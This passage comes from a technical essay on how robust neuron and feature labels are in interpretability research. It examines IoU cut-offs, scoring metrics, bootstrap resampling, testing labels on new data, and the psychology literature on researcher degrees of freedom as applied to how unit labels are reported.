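| 0.06 | 42 to 65 | 15 to 26 | 8 to 12 |
| 0.10 | 14 to 16 | 0 to 2 | 0 |

The ranges are there because the published scores are rounded to two decimals. A unit listed at 0.05 could have any score from 0.045 to 0.055, so the higher figure includes it at a cut-off of 0.05 and the lower figure does not.

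The scene network has more detectors than the sound network at every cut-off, even in the least favourable case, but the size of its lead varies. It has about twice as many at 0.04 and at least seven times as many at 0.10, so calling it "twice as interpretable" would reflect the choice of cut-off as much as the difference between the networks. Small changes in the cut-off can also alter the counts. Lowering it from 0.04 to 0.035 would add 16 scene network units whose scores are listed as 0.04 but fall just short of it.

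### Stable rankings and stable labels

Bau and colleagues wrote in 2017 that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not their qualitative results, and that "relative orderings remain stable". They did not publish counts at other cut-offs. The recount supports their claim for these three networks, although networks with closer totals could still change order.

A ranking can also depend on whether one counts detectors or concepts. Another MIT CSAIL table lists 88 detectors for 29 concepts, including ten detectors for "grass". It seems to show the scene network earlier in its training, because many of the same units have the same labels. It has 86% as many detectors as the table with 102, but less than half as many concepts.

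A single unit can still lose its label when the cut-off rises, but it cannot gain a different one, because its highest-scoring concept stays the same. At least 37 of the scene network's 102 labelled units would lose their label at a cut-off of 0.06, and at least 86 would lose it at 0.10. Unit 83, labelled "bus" with a listed score of 0.05, would lose its label at 0.06, while unit 74, labelled "car" with a score of 0.19, would keep its label at both cut-offs.

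The number of detectors can also stay nearly the same while their concepts change. The MIT page with 99 detectors appears to show the scene network at another stage of training. Its total differs from the other table's by only three, but unit 123 is labeled "tree" there, with a score of 0.04, and "mountain" in the other table, with a score of 0.05. Training presumably caused this change, not the cut-off. The tables list only the highest-scoring concept for each unit, so anyone relying on unit 123's label can't see how close the runner-up was.

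### What each score rewards

Unlike a different cut-off, a different scoring method can change which concept ranks first. The quantities p and r above are precision and recall. For whole images, precision is the share of active images that show the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs and a unit is active on 100 of them, equally strongly on each. All 100 show animals, 85 show dogs, and 10 show poodles.

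| Concept | Photographs that show it | Precision | Recall | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| dog | 150 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| poodle | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

Selecting the label by precision gives "animal", which is too broad, since the unit does not activate for 95% of animals. Recall and AUROC give "poodle", which is too narrow. IoU penalises both errors and gives "dog". All three concepts pass the 0.04 cut-off, so it does not separate the good label from the bad ones here.

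AUROC favours "poodle" because false alarms hardly lower it when a concept is rare, as in the earlier example of the dog unit. Accuracy, the share of photographs on which the unit and the concept agree, is even less useful. Accuracy is 99.2% for "dog", but it would be 99.0% for "zebra" if the dataset had a single zebra and the unit did not respond to it.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into two sanity checks, both of which start with the correct concept for a unit. The missing labels test removes the concept from a random half of the inputs that have it, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the concept to random other inputs until it is twice as common, to imitate a label that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both tests.

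Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 scores on vision and language networks in eight settings, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in every test. The table gives the results for real units, using precision and recall as defined above. The researchers swap the two names because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity.

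| Score | Units for which it fell, label too narrow | Units for which it fell, label too broad | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Three other scores passed: cosine similarity, AUPRC (which combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds) and the F1 score. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks concepts in the same order as IoU. The usual IoU cut-off of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077.

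Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a unit exactly matches a concept that occurs in a share γ of the inputs, doubling the set of inputs labeled with the concept lowers accuracy by γ, and halving it lowers accuracy by γ/2. For a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on one token in 10,000, the change is at most 0.0001, too small to notice. IoU drops from 1 to 0.5 whether the set is doubled or halved, however rare the concept is.

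Real labelling errors are not random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with narrower and broader classes from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The results for an image classifier's output units were much the same. IoU fell for 92% of units when the label was too narrow and for 99.8% when it was too broad. Precision never fell when the label was too broad.

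Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement for a metric. Cosine similarity passed, but when the researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, the metric's ability to pick out correct labels dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The added constant has no functional importance, since the next layer can absorb it. The tests also don't determine where to put the cut-off. IoU passes them whether a user accepts labels at 0.04 or at 0.4.

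The results also cast doubt on the usual check by human raters. People who look at a unit's top-activating images and say whether a label fits measure only precision, so the raters who accepted 71% of the conv5 labels in 2017 could not have noticed that a label was too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study that used a score from the passing group. One reason is that such a study would cost more, since raters would also have to judge inputs that do not activate the unit, most of which lack the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues think that reading only the strongest inputs also contributed to the BERT illusion.

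### Do "object detectors" detect objects?

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured how many images of a class a unit can miss despite high precision. They recorded the activations of thousands of AlexNet units on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Unit 1199 in layer fc6 looks like a detector for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show a monarch. This is a precision of 0.98, above the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. But these 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the dataset, 72 of which do not activate the unit at all. Computed on whole images, the IoU at this threshold is 59/1,242, or 0.048, which would just pass the cut-off of network dissection.

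A lower threshold catches more butterflies but lets in other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the best balance by maximising

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

where specificity is the share of other images that stay below the threshold. The unit reached 0.82, which sounds good, but they report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were not monarchs. Their other figures imply slightly less, at most about 98.7%.

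This is a harsh test for a rare class. Monarchs make up 0.17% of the photographs, so a unit that wrongly responded to just 1% of the others would have about 7,200 false alarms and at most 1,241 hits. Informedness does not depend on how rare the class is. However, the units also did badly at strict thresholds. The best one in the network responded more strongly to only 8% of monarchs than to any image without a monarch.

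Comparing average activations can mislead even more. Another common measure takes a unit's average activation on a class, subtracts its average on everything else, and divides the result by the sum of the two averages. One fc6 unit scored 0.93 out of 1, although only one of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to the class.

Gale and colleagues also tested units that network dissection had labelled "bus" with an IoU of at least 0.04. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the three bus classes, and counted the buses among each unit's top 100 images.

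| Network | Units labelled "bus" | Buses among the top 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 7 | 8 to 53 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 17 | 0 to 41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects | 25 | 0 to 58 |

Buses appeared in a majority of the top 100 images for only three of the 49 units, and in none of them for nine units. In VGG-16, units with a higher IoU also had more buses. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus", 0.11, had no buses in its top 100 images, while a unit with an IoU of 0.08 had 58.

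The comparison is not entirely fair to network dissection because it tests units on ImageNet that were labeled on Broden, and a change of dataset can alter a label by itself. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one class, so a response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm. All 49 units responded more strongly on average to buses than to other images. They could fairly be described as responding to buses more than to most things, which is a weaker claim than "bus detector".

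How much higher the cut-off should be depends partly on what "detector" means, as Gale and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a unit could reasonably count as a detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Since IoU is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, such a unit must have an IoU above 1/3, more than eight times the usual cut-off. No unit in the three tables from MIT comes close. A cut-off of 1/3 would be too strict for pixels, because coarse masks lose overlap even when a unit responds to the right object, but for whole images it is a much better match for what most readers would understand by "detector".

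## Testing whether a label survives other choices

A labeller can find out how much a label depends on a choice by changing that choice and checking the label again. The table lists four such tests, from the least effort to the most.

| Test | What it requires | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change the activation threshold | stored activations | a small change produces an unrelated label |
| Resample the probe dataset | stored activations | the resamples produce several unrelated labels |
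| Score the label on a second dataset | other inputs with the same concept annotated | the unit responds to the concept little more often than to other inputs |
| Try new inputs | collected or generated inputs with and without the concept | as above |

### Changing the threshold

The network has to process the probe dataset only once, because a labeller can use the stored activations to recompute the masks and scores at several thresholds, such as the top 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Recording the three highest-scoring concepts at each threshold helps, because a label that scores only slightly higher than the next concept can easily change.

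Some label changes are harmless, such as the earlier change from "lamp" to "wall" as the mask grew. It is more worrying if a unit gets an unrelated label when the threshold moves from the top 0.5% to the top 1%, because the network dissection group has used both thresholds. Someone who labels units by reading examples can read the next 20, or a sample of weaker ones, to check whether the theme continues.

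### Resampling the dataset

The bootstrap shows how much a label depends on which images happened to be in the probe dataset. The labeller draws N images at random with replacement from a dataset of N, so some images appear several times in the resample and about 37% don't appear at all.

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng run an unchanged labelling method on 100 resamples of the probe dataset and count how often it assigns each concept. They then add concepts to a set, most frequent first, until the set covers at least 95 of the resamples. Suppose a unit gets the label "bus" 70 times, "truck" 20 times, "van" six times and four other labels once each. The set is then "bus", "truck" and "van", which together cover 96 resamples. A reader could summarise these as "large vehicle", but if a set contained "pool table"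 and "horse", no single label would be reliable.

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to network dissection and CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the appendix, they added two newer image networks, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base. The figures are averages over units.

| Network | Method | Resamples that gave the most common label | Concepts needed to cover 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
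| ResNet-50 | network dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | network dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | network dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that network dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses where a concept appears in the image. That cannot be the whole explanation, because network dissection also uses location on ConvNeXt-Base, where it is the less stable method. Stability on one network is therefore weak evidence of stability on another, and a labeller needs to run the test on the network in question.

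They also observed that CLIP-Dissect tends to give abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", while network dissection gives concrete ones. This difference may come from the vocabulary as much as from the method, because an annotated image dataset has few abstract concepts.

Resampling takes little time because the activations can be reused. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, with Broden's concepts as the vocabulary, computing the activations took 212 seconds and 100 resamples added 65 seconds. With 20,000 English words as the vocabulary, the activations took 278 seconds and the resamples took 349. In network dissection, a labeller who keeps the threshold fixed can also save work by storing the overlap and combined area for each image, then counting some images more often than others in each resample.

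People who read top-activating examples can use the same test, but they should remove duplicates, which would otherwise take up several places in a top-ten list. They should also resample whole documents, because neighbouring passages are often alike.

### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues also ask how far a score measured on a sample can be from its true value, the score on the whole population of inputs from which the sample came. They answer this by treating labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network h that fits human labels, by minimising a loss L on the training data. Labelling searches a list C for a concept c that fits a unit f, by maximising a similarity score on the probe dataset:

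ĥ = argmin L(h; training data)

ĉ = argmax sim(f, c; probe dataset), over all c in C

A network can fit its training data better than it fits new data. In the same way, the winning concept can owe part of its score to chance, especially if it had many competitors. Learning theory limits this error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured score lies within a distance r of its true score. For IoU,

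r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

where |C| is the number of concepts and n is the number of images in the union, meaning those that activate the unit, show the concept, or both. The paper's summary table defines the terms for n as shares of the dataset, but the derivation in the appendix requires counts.

With the 1,197 concepts of Broden and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 10.8, which gives these limits:

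| Images in the union | r |
|---|---|
| 800 | 0.08 |
| 1,500 | 0.06 |
| 13,500 | 0.02 |
| 54,000 | 0.01 |

These errors are large compared with typical scores. The acceptance cut-off is 0.04, and few of the labelled units in MIT CSAIL's tables reach 0.10. Choosing the concept with the highest measured score doubles the possible error, because that score may be too high by r while the truly best concept's score is too low by r. With 1,500 images in the union, the chosen concept's true score could be 0.12 below the best concept's.

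Broden is too small to give much better limits. A unit active on 0.5% of Broden's 63,305 images is active on 317, and the average object appears in 491 images. The union therefore has at most 808 images, so r is at least 0.08. Reducing r to 0.02 with the same proportions would take more than a million images.

The comparison with published scores is rough, because those scores are computed over pixels, while the calculation treats each image as one observation. Treating each pixel as an observation would make n much larger, but neighbouring pixels are too similar to be independent.

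The bound also covers the worst case, so actual errors are usually smaller. For a true IoU of 0.05 and 1,500 images, a normal approximation that allows for all 1,197 concepts gives an error of about 0.023 instead of 0.06. The bound depends on the number of concepts only through a logarithm, so expanding the vocabulary to 20,000 concepts raises it only from 0.060 to 0.067.

For other scores, n is the number of active images (precision), the number of images with the concept (recall), or the number of images in the whole dataset (accuracy). Yan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations, in which accuracy needed the fewest images and AUROC and recall did badly for a concept present in one image in 1,000. They suggest considering this when choosing a score, but accuracy is still a poor choice for rare concepts because it hardly distinguishes between them.

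### What 100 resamples guarantee

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the chance that their set S contains the right concept. They assume that this concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other by at least Δ. A single labelling run then goes wrong with probability at most p, which for IoU is

p = 2|C| exp(−nΔ²/2)

If k of the K resamples gave a label in S, the published theorem states that

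P(right concept in S) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K−i), for i from 0 to K − k − 1

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the K resamples. The upper limit of this sum appears to be a mistake. If all 100 resamples agree, k is 100 and the sum has no terms, so the most stable possible result would come with no guarantee at all.

The first step of the published proof leads to a stronger result. If the right concept is missing from S, then all k resamples covered by S gave a wrong label. At least k of the K runs therefore went wrong. If the runs are independent, the chance of fewer than k errors is at least

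Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(K−i), for i from 0 to k − 1

so the sum should run to k − 1. A later step in the proof uses the wrong end of the binomial distribution. With K = 100, k = 95 and p = 0.05, the published limit gives a guarantee of 44%, while the corrected one gives almost exactly 100%.

The corrected figure overstates the guarantee because it treats the runs as independent. All the resamples come from one dataset, so if that dataset happens to be unrepresentative, most of them can be wrong together. Markov's inequality gives a safer bound that doesn't need independence. If each of K runs has at most a probability p of being wrong, the expected number of wrong runs is at most Kp, and the chance of k or more wrong runs is at most Kp/k. In the example this is 5/95, which leaves a guarantee of 94.7%, about the same as for a single run. Even this is approximate, because a resample repeats some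 images and is not a fresh sample from the population.

The required lead Δ is another obstacle. With 1,500 images in the union, p falls to 0.05 only if the right concept leads every other by 0.12, which is more than most units score in total. With a lead of 0.02, the formula gives p above 1,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability. For typical units, the set therefore describes well how much the label varies between resamples, but gives no useful guarantee of containing the right concept.

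### Sampling variation and a change of dataset

All of these results assume that the probe dataset is a random sample of the inputs the labeller cares about, as Yan and colleagues' project page states. Resampling cannot test this assumption, because every resample of ADE20k consists of ADE20k photographs, with the same concept names and nearly the same base rates. A label can therefore be stable in every resample and still change on another dataset. For example, 100 resamples of Quora questions might all yield the label "song titles" for BERT's neuron 221, although the neuron shows other themes in other corpora.

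Resampling provides a baseline for comparisons between datasets. If a unit gets its most common label in a share q of resamples, two resamples agree with a probability between q² and q. For network dissection on ResNet-50, q averages 79.2%, which implies that 21% to 37% of labels would differ between two resamples of the same dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues found very different labels for 49% or 56% of units when they switched from ADE20k to Pascal. These figures are not directly comparable because they studied another network and did not count mild differences. Still, sampling alone probably explains some but not all of the disagreement they found. On ConvNeXt-Base, 72% to 92% of labels would differ between resamples, so switching datasets there would reveal almost nothing about the datasets.

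Evidence from language models also suggests that sampling can account for much of the apparent effect of a corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues, who found unstable scores across repeated draws from one corpus, also scored the same features on the Pile, web text from C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub. The table shows how consistent each score was, with values below 0.5 again counting as poor. Each pair gives the figure for Pythia-160M first, then the one for Apertus-8B.

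| What a language model does with the label | New draw, same corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the activation of each token | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Picks out the texts that activate the feature | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Judges whether marked tokens fit the label | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Judges whether strongly activating texts fit the label | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.12, 0.11 |

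Only the score for marked tokens was clearly less consistent across corpora than across draws from the same corpus. The other scores changed at least about as much with a new draw as with a new corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the Pile with C4, which are both general text. For the score based on predicted activations, the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict, which is hard to explain by subject matter.

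One recommendation is to repeat the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting any scores. The scores pass if their consistency is at least 0.5 and the best features overlap between draws at least twice as much as expected by chance. This tests the scores that people use to judge labels, not the labels themselves.

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured both kinds of variation on one scale. Wilam started from a concept and looked for the neurons that respond to it, the reverse of labelling. The concepts were elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, and the network was OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for code. A program generated short code samples containing each element and varied the names, nesting, length and surrounding code at rates measured in 253,398 real Python files.

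Wilam generated two sets of code in this way, calculated a response for every neuron from each set, and used the distance between the two results as the unit of noise. Changing the proportions of the varied properties, which imitates a change of dataset, moved the result by a median of 2.34 of these units, so the mix of inputs mattered more than the random draw. The true ratio may be lower, because the two sets shared the same basic code structures and so differed less than two fully independent sets would.

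### Scoring the label on a second dataset

To test a label on a second dataset, the labeller keeps the label and activation threshold fixed and measures how often the unit is active on inputs with and without the concept. Bau and colleagues did something similar in 2020 when they tested their "airplane" unit as a classifier on ImageNet.

IoU is a poor score for this purpose because it depends on how common the concept is in the dataset. Suppose that in every dataset, a unit is active on 80% of bus images and 1% of other images. Its IoU is 0.67 if buses appear in 5% of the images, but 0.07 if they appear in 0.1%. Comparing the two activation rates across datasets avoids this problem.

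Before concluding that a label has failed, the labeller should check that the second dataset uses the same name for the concept and contains enough examples. A measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points with 20 examples, and still about 10 with 100. If the failure is real, the label may only need to be narrower. For example, if a "bus" unit responds to buses in street photographs but not in aerial ones, "bus seen from the street" may be correct.

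Passing the test shows that the unit responds to the concept in both datasets, but another concept might fit the unit better in the second one. To check, the labeller has to rerun the whole labelling method on the second dataset.

### Collecting new images

If no other dataset has annotations for the concept, a labeller can search for pictures of it. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues did this for 64 neurons of a ResNet50V2 trained to recognise ten kinds of scene from ADE20k (*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, 2024). They labelled each neuron with three methods: CLIP-Dissect, the language model GPT-4, and concept induction, which uses logical rules to find a description that fits the images that activate the neuron but not the images that don't.

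For each label, they collected up to about 200 pictures from Google Images and used 80% of them for the main test. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of these pictures activated the neuron. They used the remaining pictures to test whether the neuron responded more strongly to pictures of its own label than to pictures of the others.

| Labelling method | Neurons with a confirmed label, out of 64 | Of these, significantly stronger response |
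|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 |

Most labels failed, whichever method produced them. One label that passed, "crosswalk", belonged to a neuron that was active on 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (89%) and on 29% of the pictures for other labels. Most of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate it were computer-generated, whereas the network was trained on photographs. Some of the pictures for other labels that activated it showed roads, so the neuron may respond to road features in general.

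The 80% rule does not count false alarms, and this matters more in a later study. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the test on a different network, trained on scenes from another dataset, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, 29 of which also responded significantly more strongly to their own label. But for 18 of the 32, more than half of the pictures for other labels also activated the neuron.

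| Label | Active on pictures of the concept | Active on other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 81% | 23% |
| dishwasher | 96% | 25% |
| field | 94% | 75% |
| fence | 99% | 78% |

The label "fence" easily passes the significance test, which detects any reliable difference, even a small one, but it is a poor guide to when the neuron is active. A low threshold is probably part of the cause. The median activations that Sen Sarma and colleagues report indicate that they counted any value above zero as active. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but fewer labels might be confirmed.

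### Generating new images

An image generator can produce pictures of a label when existing ones are hard to find. *CoSy* compares a unit's activations on generated pictures of its label with those on ordinary photographs. The score is the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Kopf and colleagues first tested the method on output units, whose correct labels they knew. Correct labels scored 0.98 to 0.99 on four networks and random labels scored 0.44 to 0.49, so the score can distinguish a correct label from a completely wrong one.

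They then tested 50 units in the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Labels from CLIP-Dissect had an average AUROC of 0.95, while those from MILAN, a model trained to describe image regions in words, averaged 0.44. MILAN's low score may be partly due to the image generator, because MILAN often gives labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas". High scores can also mislead, because AUROC hardly penalises labels that are too narrow.

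*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses a stricter test. Its method, SIEVE, groups a unit's top-activating images by similarity, proposes concepts for each group and generates pictures of each one. It then measures the activation rate, the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one ResNet-18 unit with two plausible labels, the activation rate was 98% for pictures of "curly dense coat" and 26% for pictures of "small round beards".

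The table gives average rates for the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Unrelated pictures would pass about 1% of the time if they resembled the probe images.

| Labelling method | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network dissection | 45.0% |
| CLIP-Dissect, 3,000 common words | 57.9% |
| SIEVE without verification | 72.9% |
| SIEVE | 86.3% |

Labels from network dissection thus carry information about the unit, but more than half of the pictures generated from them do not activate it strongly. The 86.3% for SIEVE is high partly because the method discards labels with below-average rates and then averages the rest. The 72.9% is a fairer comparison with the other methods, although SIEVE also leaves out units that show no clear preference.

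Generated pictures are less useful for networks trained on unusual images. For a network trained on satellite photographs, the average rate for CLIP-Dissect labels was 43%, compared with 57% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generator tends to draw forests and rivers as seen from the ground, so a correct label may fail. A wrong label can also pass, because a generated picture of a horse will often include grass, which would activate a unit that detects grass but is labelled "horse". Pictures of fields without horses would reveal the mistake, but a random set of photographs might not.

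### Writing new text

Such matched controls are easier to produce for text. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a language model to test labels of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2. For each label, the testing model writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then revises the label up to four times based on the errors and ranks all versions on seven measures.

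One feature was first labeled as expressions of knowledge and understanding in technical troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it responded mainly to informal French. The first label described the subject of the top examples but not their language. More examples from the same source might have led to the same error.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model that wrote the labels. This is weak evidence that revision helps. Each original label competed with four revised ones, so a revised label would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally likely to do so. The French example is more convincing, because new texts contradicted a specific label and suggested a better one.

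## Reporting the choices, and judging a label when they were not reported

A labeller who has tried several thresholds or datasets has to choose which result to publish. Psychologists have studied such choices since the early 2010s, when many published findings in their field failed to replicate, and much of what they learned applies to unit labels.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as which observations to exclude. In about 30 articles, they found that some researchers discarded the fastest 2.5% of reaction times as "too fast", while others discarded everything below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each rule is defensible, so a researcher who tries several can keep the one that gives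 the result they hoped for.

To measure the effect, they simulated experiments with two groups of 20 random numbers drawn from the same distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. A single test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. They ran several versions of the analysis on each experiment and counted how often at least one was significant.

| Freedom allowed | False positives |
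|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Test two outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and choose which to compare | 12.6% |
| Two outcomes and extra observations | 14.4% |
| The same two, plus gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment, in which students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = 0.04). The first write-up didn't mention a third song, ten other survey questions, or that they had checked the results after about every ten participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, without which p was 0.33.

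*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains that a researcher can go wrong in this way after running only one analysis. The usual error rate assumes that the researcher fixed the choices in the analysis in advance. It no longer applies if the researcher looked at the data and then picked a sensible analysis, because different data would have led to a different one. Gelman and Loken regret that words like "fishing" suggest a deliberate search, because researchers who know they ran only one test then assume that the problem does not concern them.

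People who label units by reading examples can easily do the same. Suppose a labeller reads a unit's top ten examples and stops if they share a theme, but otherwise tries another corpus. In the 2021 BERT study, an annotator saw a pattern in about 33% of the sets of random sentences. With two independent sets, the chance of seeing a pattern in at least one would be 1 − 0.67², or 55%. The labeller would report one label from one corpus and might never think of the first attempt as an analysis.

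*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes running every reasonable version of an analysis and publishing all the results. It reanalyses two experiments that had linked women's fertility to their religious and political attitudes, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. The analysis involved five open choices, including which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one partner counts as single. In the first experiment, these choices gave 120 consistent combinations. The published effect on religiosity had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 versions (6%) were significant, about as many as chance would produce. In the second experiment, 88 of 210 versions (42%) were significant.

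The full set of results also shows which choices matter. In the second experiment, much of the variation came from the ambiguous answer about dating. Wording that answer more clearly would have reduced the 120 versions of the first experiment to 40. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a more recent guide to the method, describes such choices as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory, a description that also fits the top 0.5% threshold.

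### Counting the analyses behind a label

A labeller with three probe datasets, four activation thresholds and three acceptance cut-offs can run 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 analyses of the same unit. Changing the cut-off can remove a label but not replace it with another, so these analyses can produce at most 12 different labels.

The number of units that pass also depends on how an author combines the analyses. In MIT CSAIL's table for the scene network, 102 of 256 units (40%) passed. If four analyses each passed 40% of units independently, the share that passed at least one would be

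1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87

and the share that passed all four would be 0.4⁴, or 3%. Real analyses of one network overlap, because a unit that passes one is more likely to pass another. The share that passes at least one therefore lies between 40% and 87%, and the share that passes all four between 3% and 40%. Different cut-offs overlap completely, since any unit that passes at 0.10 also passes at 0.04.

Picking the analysis with the highest IoU tends to favour loose thresholds and general labels such as colours, so it does not solve the problem.

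The comparison with psychology is limited because a significance level of 5% corresponds to a known error rate and an IoU of 0.04 does not. Also, the 120 versions of the fertility study all addressed the same question, but changing the probe dataset can change the question about the unit. "Bus" on street photographs and "black" on skin photographs may both correctly describe what the unit does on those images. An author who runs all 36 analyses should therefore list the results for each dataset separately.

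### What labelling papers disclose

The 2017 paper "Network Dissection" reports its dataset, quantile and cut-off, and many later studies reused them. Sharing a default leaves researchers less room to pick a threshold that suits their results.

However, using a default does not make the threshold less arbitrary. Steegen et al. make the same point about preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data. This stops them from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, but readers still see only one analysis and cannot tell whether others would give the same result. If the top 0.5% suits a unit badly, everyone who uses that default will get the same poor label, so their agreement is not evidence that the label is right.

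The table covers six labelling methods published between 2017 and 2026. All six papers state where their inputs came from and which activations they used, and all varied at least one choice.

| Work | Probe dataset | Activations used | Choice varied | Effect reported as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017, with the journal version | Broden | top 0.5% | threshold | mix of label categories, a few examples |
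| Oikarinen and Weng, 2022 | several, including ImageNet and Broden | top 100 images, weighted by rank | images, word list, score | average similarity to the true names |
| La Rosa and colleagues, 2023 | mainly ADE20k | five clusters | threshold, number of clusters | mix of label categories, share of new labels |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | RedPajama-v2, the Pile | 40 passages per feature | corpus, way of choosing passages | average scores |
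| La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025 | ADE20k, bird photographs | five ranges | source of the outlines | share of concepts that changed |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues, 2026 | generated pictures | average activation | image generator | average scores |

As the last column shows, most of these papers report how a choice affected an average or the mix of labels, which can stay the same while many individual labels change. Only the 2023 and 2025 papers counted changed labels or concepts, and they did so for changes in the number of clusters and the source of the outlines. None of the six gives the share of labels that would change with another probe dataset or a slightly different quantile, and neither does *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026).

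The sample is small, and every paper in it introduces or develops a labelling method. Papers that only use labels in passing probably disclose less.

### Arbitrary, tuned and justified choices

According to Steegen et al., a multiverse analysis should include every plausible option, but if one option is clearly the most appropriate, results from the others are uninformative. Readers therefore need to know why an author made each choice.

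The cut-off of 0.04 is an arbitrary default. Using it is fine, but nobody has shown that it is better than 0.03 or 0.06, so an author should report how many labels would remain at nearby cut-offs.

Researchers tune other choices to the labels they produce. Someone who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the most recognisable objects makes the labels look better without learning more about the units. Tuning is easier to defend if the researcher states the rule for choosing and applies it to separate data, as Bau and colleagues did in their 2018 work on image generators.

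The label's purpose can also justify the choice of dataset and threshold. Suppose an engineer wants a warning whenever a unit's activation exceeds 8.0 on pictures from a traffic camera. The engineer should test the label on pictures from that camera with a threshold of 8.0, whatever the label would be at the top 0.5% of Broden. The reason given for using the top 0.5% does not refer to how people will use the label.

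### Fact sheets and statistical estimates

Several researchers have proposed standard forms for describing methods that explain neural networks and other models. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) lists 36 properties that such a form should cover, grouped into functional, operational, usability, safety and validation requirements. One property is provenance, which is whether an explanation comes from the model, a dataset or both. Two others are sources of uncertainty, and caveats and assumptions.

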